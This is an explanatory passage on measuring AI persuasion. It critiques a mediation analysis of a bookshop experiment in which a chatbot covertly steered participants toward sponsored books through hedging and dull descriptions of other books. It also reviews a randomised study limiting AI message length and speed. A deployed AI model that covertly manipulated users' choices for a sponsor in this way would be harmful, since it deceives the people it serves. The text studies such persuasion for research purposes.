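A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Salvi and colleagues used one in their bookshop experiment, where the outcome was the book people chose, which is a behaviour rather than an attitude. The share of participants who picked a sponsored book fell from 61.2% with open persuasion to 40.7% when the chatbot was told to hide its intent. The researchers wanted to know how much of this 20.5-point gap came from the chatbot using different tactics.

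The analysis starts from the gap in each conversation between how often a code applied to sponsored books and to the others, with a positive gap favouring the sponsored books. It then has two steps. The first estimates how much the instruction to conceal changed each gap; call this *a*. The second estimates how strongly each gap predicts the choice of a sponsored book among participants who had the same instruction and the same chatbot model; call this *b*. The second step uses this equation:

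choice = *b*₁ × gap₁ + … + *b*₁₁ × gap₁₁ + instruction and chatbot model + error

Multiplying *a* by *b* gives the part of the effect that runs through one tactic. Adding up all eleven gives the indirect effect, and whatever remains is the direct effect:

total effect = direct effect + sum of (*a* × *b*)

Three tactics significantly predicted what people chose. The products below are rough, because they come from rounded averages.

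| Tactic | Gap when open | Gap when concealed | Change (*a*) | Coefficient (*b*) | *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understated description | 42 points | 8 points | 34 points | 18.9 | 6.4 points |
| Personalization | 65 points | 33 points | 32 points | 11.8 | 3.8 points |
| Active hedging | 55 points | 38 points | 17 points | 20.9 | 3.6 points |

Hedging about ordinary books was the strongest predictor. Participants were an estimated 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about every ordinary book and no sponsored one than when it hedged about both kinds equally often. The 95% intervals for hedging (10.9 to 31.0) and for dull descriptions of ordinary books (7.7 to 30.0) overlap a great deal, so dull descriptions could easily be the stronger predictor. Dull descriptions also seem to account for more of the difference between open and concealed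 persuasion, because the chatbot nearly stopped writing them when it had to be subtle.

Across all eleven tactics, the indirect effect was 11.8 points, or 57% of the gap (95% interval 5.9 to 17.6 points, or 29% to 86% of the gap).

#### Why the second step isn't causal

The study assigned participants to a version of the chatbot at random, so the instruction to conceal caused the drop in hedging. It did not randomize the amount of hedging, which varied between conversations, and whatever led the chatbot to hedge more or less may also have affected what the participant chose.

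Suppose a participant asks for a fast-paced thriller, and the sponsored book is the only thriller on the list. The chatbot can truthfully say that the book matches the request and warn that the others are slow, so both personalization and hedging will be high. The participant will probably choose the thriller, as they would have from a plain list. In another conversation, the sponsored book is a slow family saga, so the chatbot can truthfully say less in its favor, and the participant picks something else. Across many such conversations, hedging and personalization will predict sales even if neither changes anybody's mind.

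Random sponsorship doesn't solve this, because in any one conversation the sponsored book can still suit the participant very well or very badly. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that features of the conversation may have encouraged both the tactics and the choice, and describe the coefficients as associations. Half of the calculation behind the 57% is causal, but the other half relies on these coefficients, so the 57% isn't a causal estimate.

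Researchers could reduce the problem by measuring how well each book fits the participant's request before the chatbot describes it, and including this measure in the equation. The search system that retrieved the books already calculates a similarity score between the request and each book, and that score would be a reasonable start.

The share also depends on what the researchers measure. When Salvi and colleagues replaced the eleven codes with measures from a word-counting program, mainly the length of the descriptions, these accounted for 74% of the gap. Since 57% and 74% add up to more than 100%, the codes and the word counts must partly measure the same behaviour. With both in the equation, the gap fell to 1.7 points. The measurements thoroughly describe the difference between the two chatbots, but they do not show which part of it persuaded people.

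Coding errors also affect the split. When a tactic is coded with random errors, its coefficient usually shrinks, and the analysis attributes some of its effect to related measures that are more accurate. Word counts are exact, but understated descriptions had the lowest agreement of the common codes, for both the researchers and the models. Part of the effect attributed to length may therefore be due to understated descriptions.

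Comparing conversations can't reveal the effect of a tactic that the chatbot uses in all of them. The openly persuasive chatbot gave sponsored books exaggerated praise in nearly every conversation, and the praise didn't significantly predict what people chose. This doesn't show that the praise had no effect, because there were hardly any conversations without it to compare against.

One result does fit the idea that tactics matter. When participants saw a "Sponsored" label and a warning, the chatbot described the books much as before, and the proportion who chose a sponsored book fell only slightly, to 55.5%. The indirect effect for this comparison was close to zero, as expected if the chatbot's behaviour didn't change.

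### Limiting the AI's speed and message length

Researchers can also keep the persuader's goal fixed and restrict how it writes. In their 2026 study at the UK AI Security Institute, Hackenburg and colleagues gave one group of participants an AI that had to match a champion debater's message length and reply time. It averaged 55 words per message instead of 294, and waited about 92 seconds before replying instead of under one.

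The limits reduced the AI's persuasion by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5) and removed its entire advantage over debaters who had practised against it. Conversations had just as many turns, so participants weren't simply giving up on a slow partner. Checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

This is stronger evidence than any observed association because the researchers assigned the change at random. It shows that speed, length or something that depends on them makes the AI more persuasive, but not that the missing claims were the reason. A short message also has less room to explain, answer objections or tell a vivid story, and a delay of a minute and a half could make a conversation partner seem less sure of itself.

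If the 0.30 points per claim from the earlier study applied here, losing 25 claims should have reduced the effect by about 7.5 points. The actual loss was 0.17 points per claim. Perhaps each claim adds less when there are already many, so going from 12 to 37 matters less than going from 3 to 12 would. Hackenburg and colleagues use the logarithm of the number of claims in this study, which builds in that assumption. The models, participants and issues also differed between the two studies.

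Participants' own ratings offer a check that doesn't depend on a model coder. Participants rated the limited AI about 12 points lower on argument strength and on how much they felt they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much, and they found it more human. This pattern fits the idea that the limited AI mainly lacked information. However, people who have just been persuaded may remember the arguments as stronger, so the lower ratings could partly result from the weaker persuasion.

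The researchers also compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness, and after adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI. Again, they had not randomised the number of claims. AI systems that make many claims also differ from debaters who make a few in fluency, speed and breadth of knowledge, and with 13 groups there is little chance of separating the effects of these differences from the effect of the claims. When the researchers put the numbers of words and claims into one analysis, claims were the better predictor, which is at least mild evidence that adding words without adding claims isn't enough.

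The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well (75%). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of claims matters whether or not they are true. This is plausible because participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. But the prediction could also be weaker because the fact-checker was harsher on some persuaders than others.

The associations described above all concern attitudes immediately after a conversation, and they may not hold for other outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A tactic associated with a large immediate change might therefore have no more lasting effect than one associated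 with a small change.

### Randomising one tactic at a time

Researchers could test the claims question directly by giving two persuaders the same length and speed limits and telling one to fill its messages with facts and the other to explain a few facts. To test guilt, they could use software to randomly assign the persuader, in the third turn of each conversation, to appeal to guilt or not in its next message. Resistant participants would then get the appeal as often as open ones.

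The main analysis should compare everyone assigned to receive the appeal with everyone who wasn't, whatever the persuader wrote. This comparison doesn't use the labels, so coding errors can't bias it. The coder should check how often the persuader followed the instruction to use the appeal.

Researchers may then want the effect of the appeal itself, allowing for persuaders that ignored the instruction or used guilt without being told to. If the instruction affects attitudes only through guilt, they can calculate:

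effect of the tactic = difference in attitudes / difference in how often the tactic occurs

When a tactic's effect is estimated from an instruction to use it, coding errors like these make the tactic look more powerful than it is. Suppose the instruction raises the true share of conversations with a guilt appeal from 10% to 70% and raises attitude change by 1.2 points. The effect of guilt is 1.2 / 0.6, or 2 points. A coder with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5% would report shares of 10.5% and 43.5%. Dividing 1.2 by the reported difference of 0.33 gives 3.6 points, nearly twice the true effect. A few hundred human labels from each group would be enough to detect an error of this size and correct the denominator.
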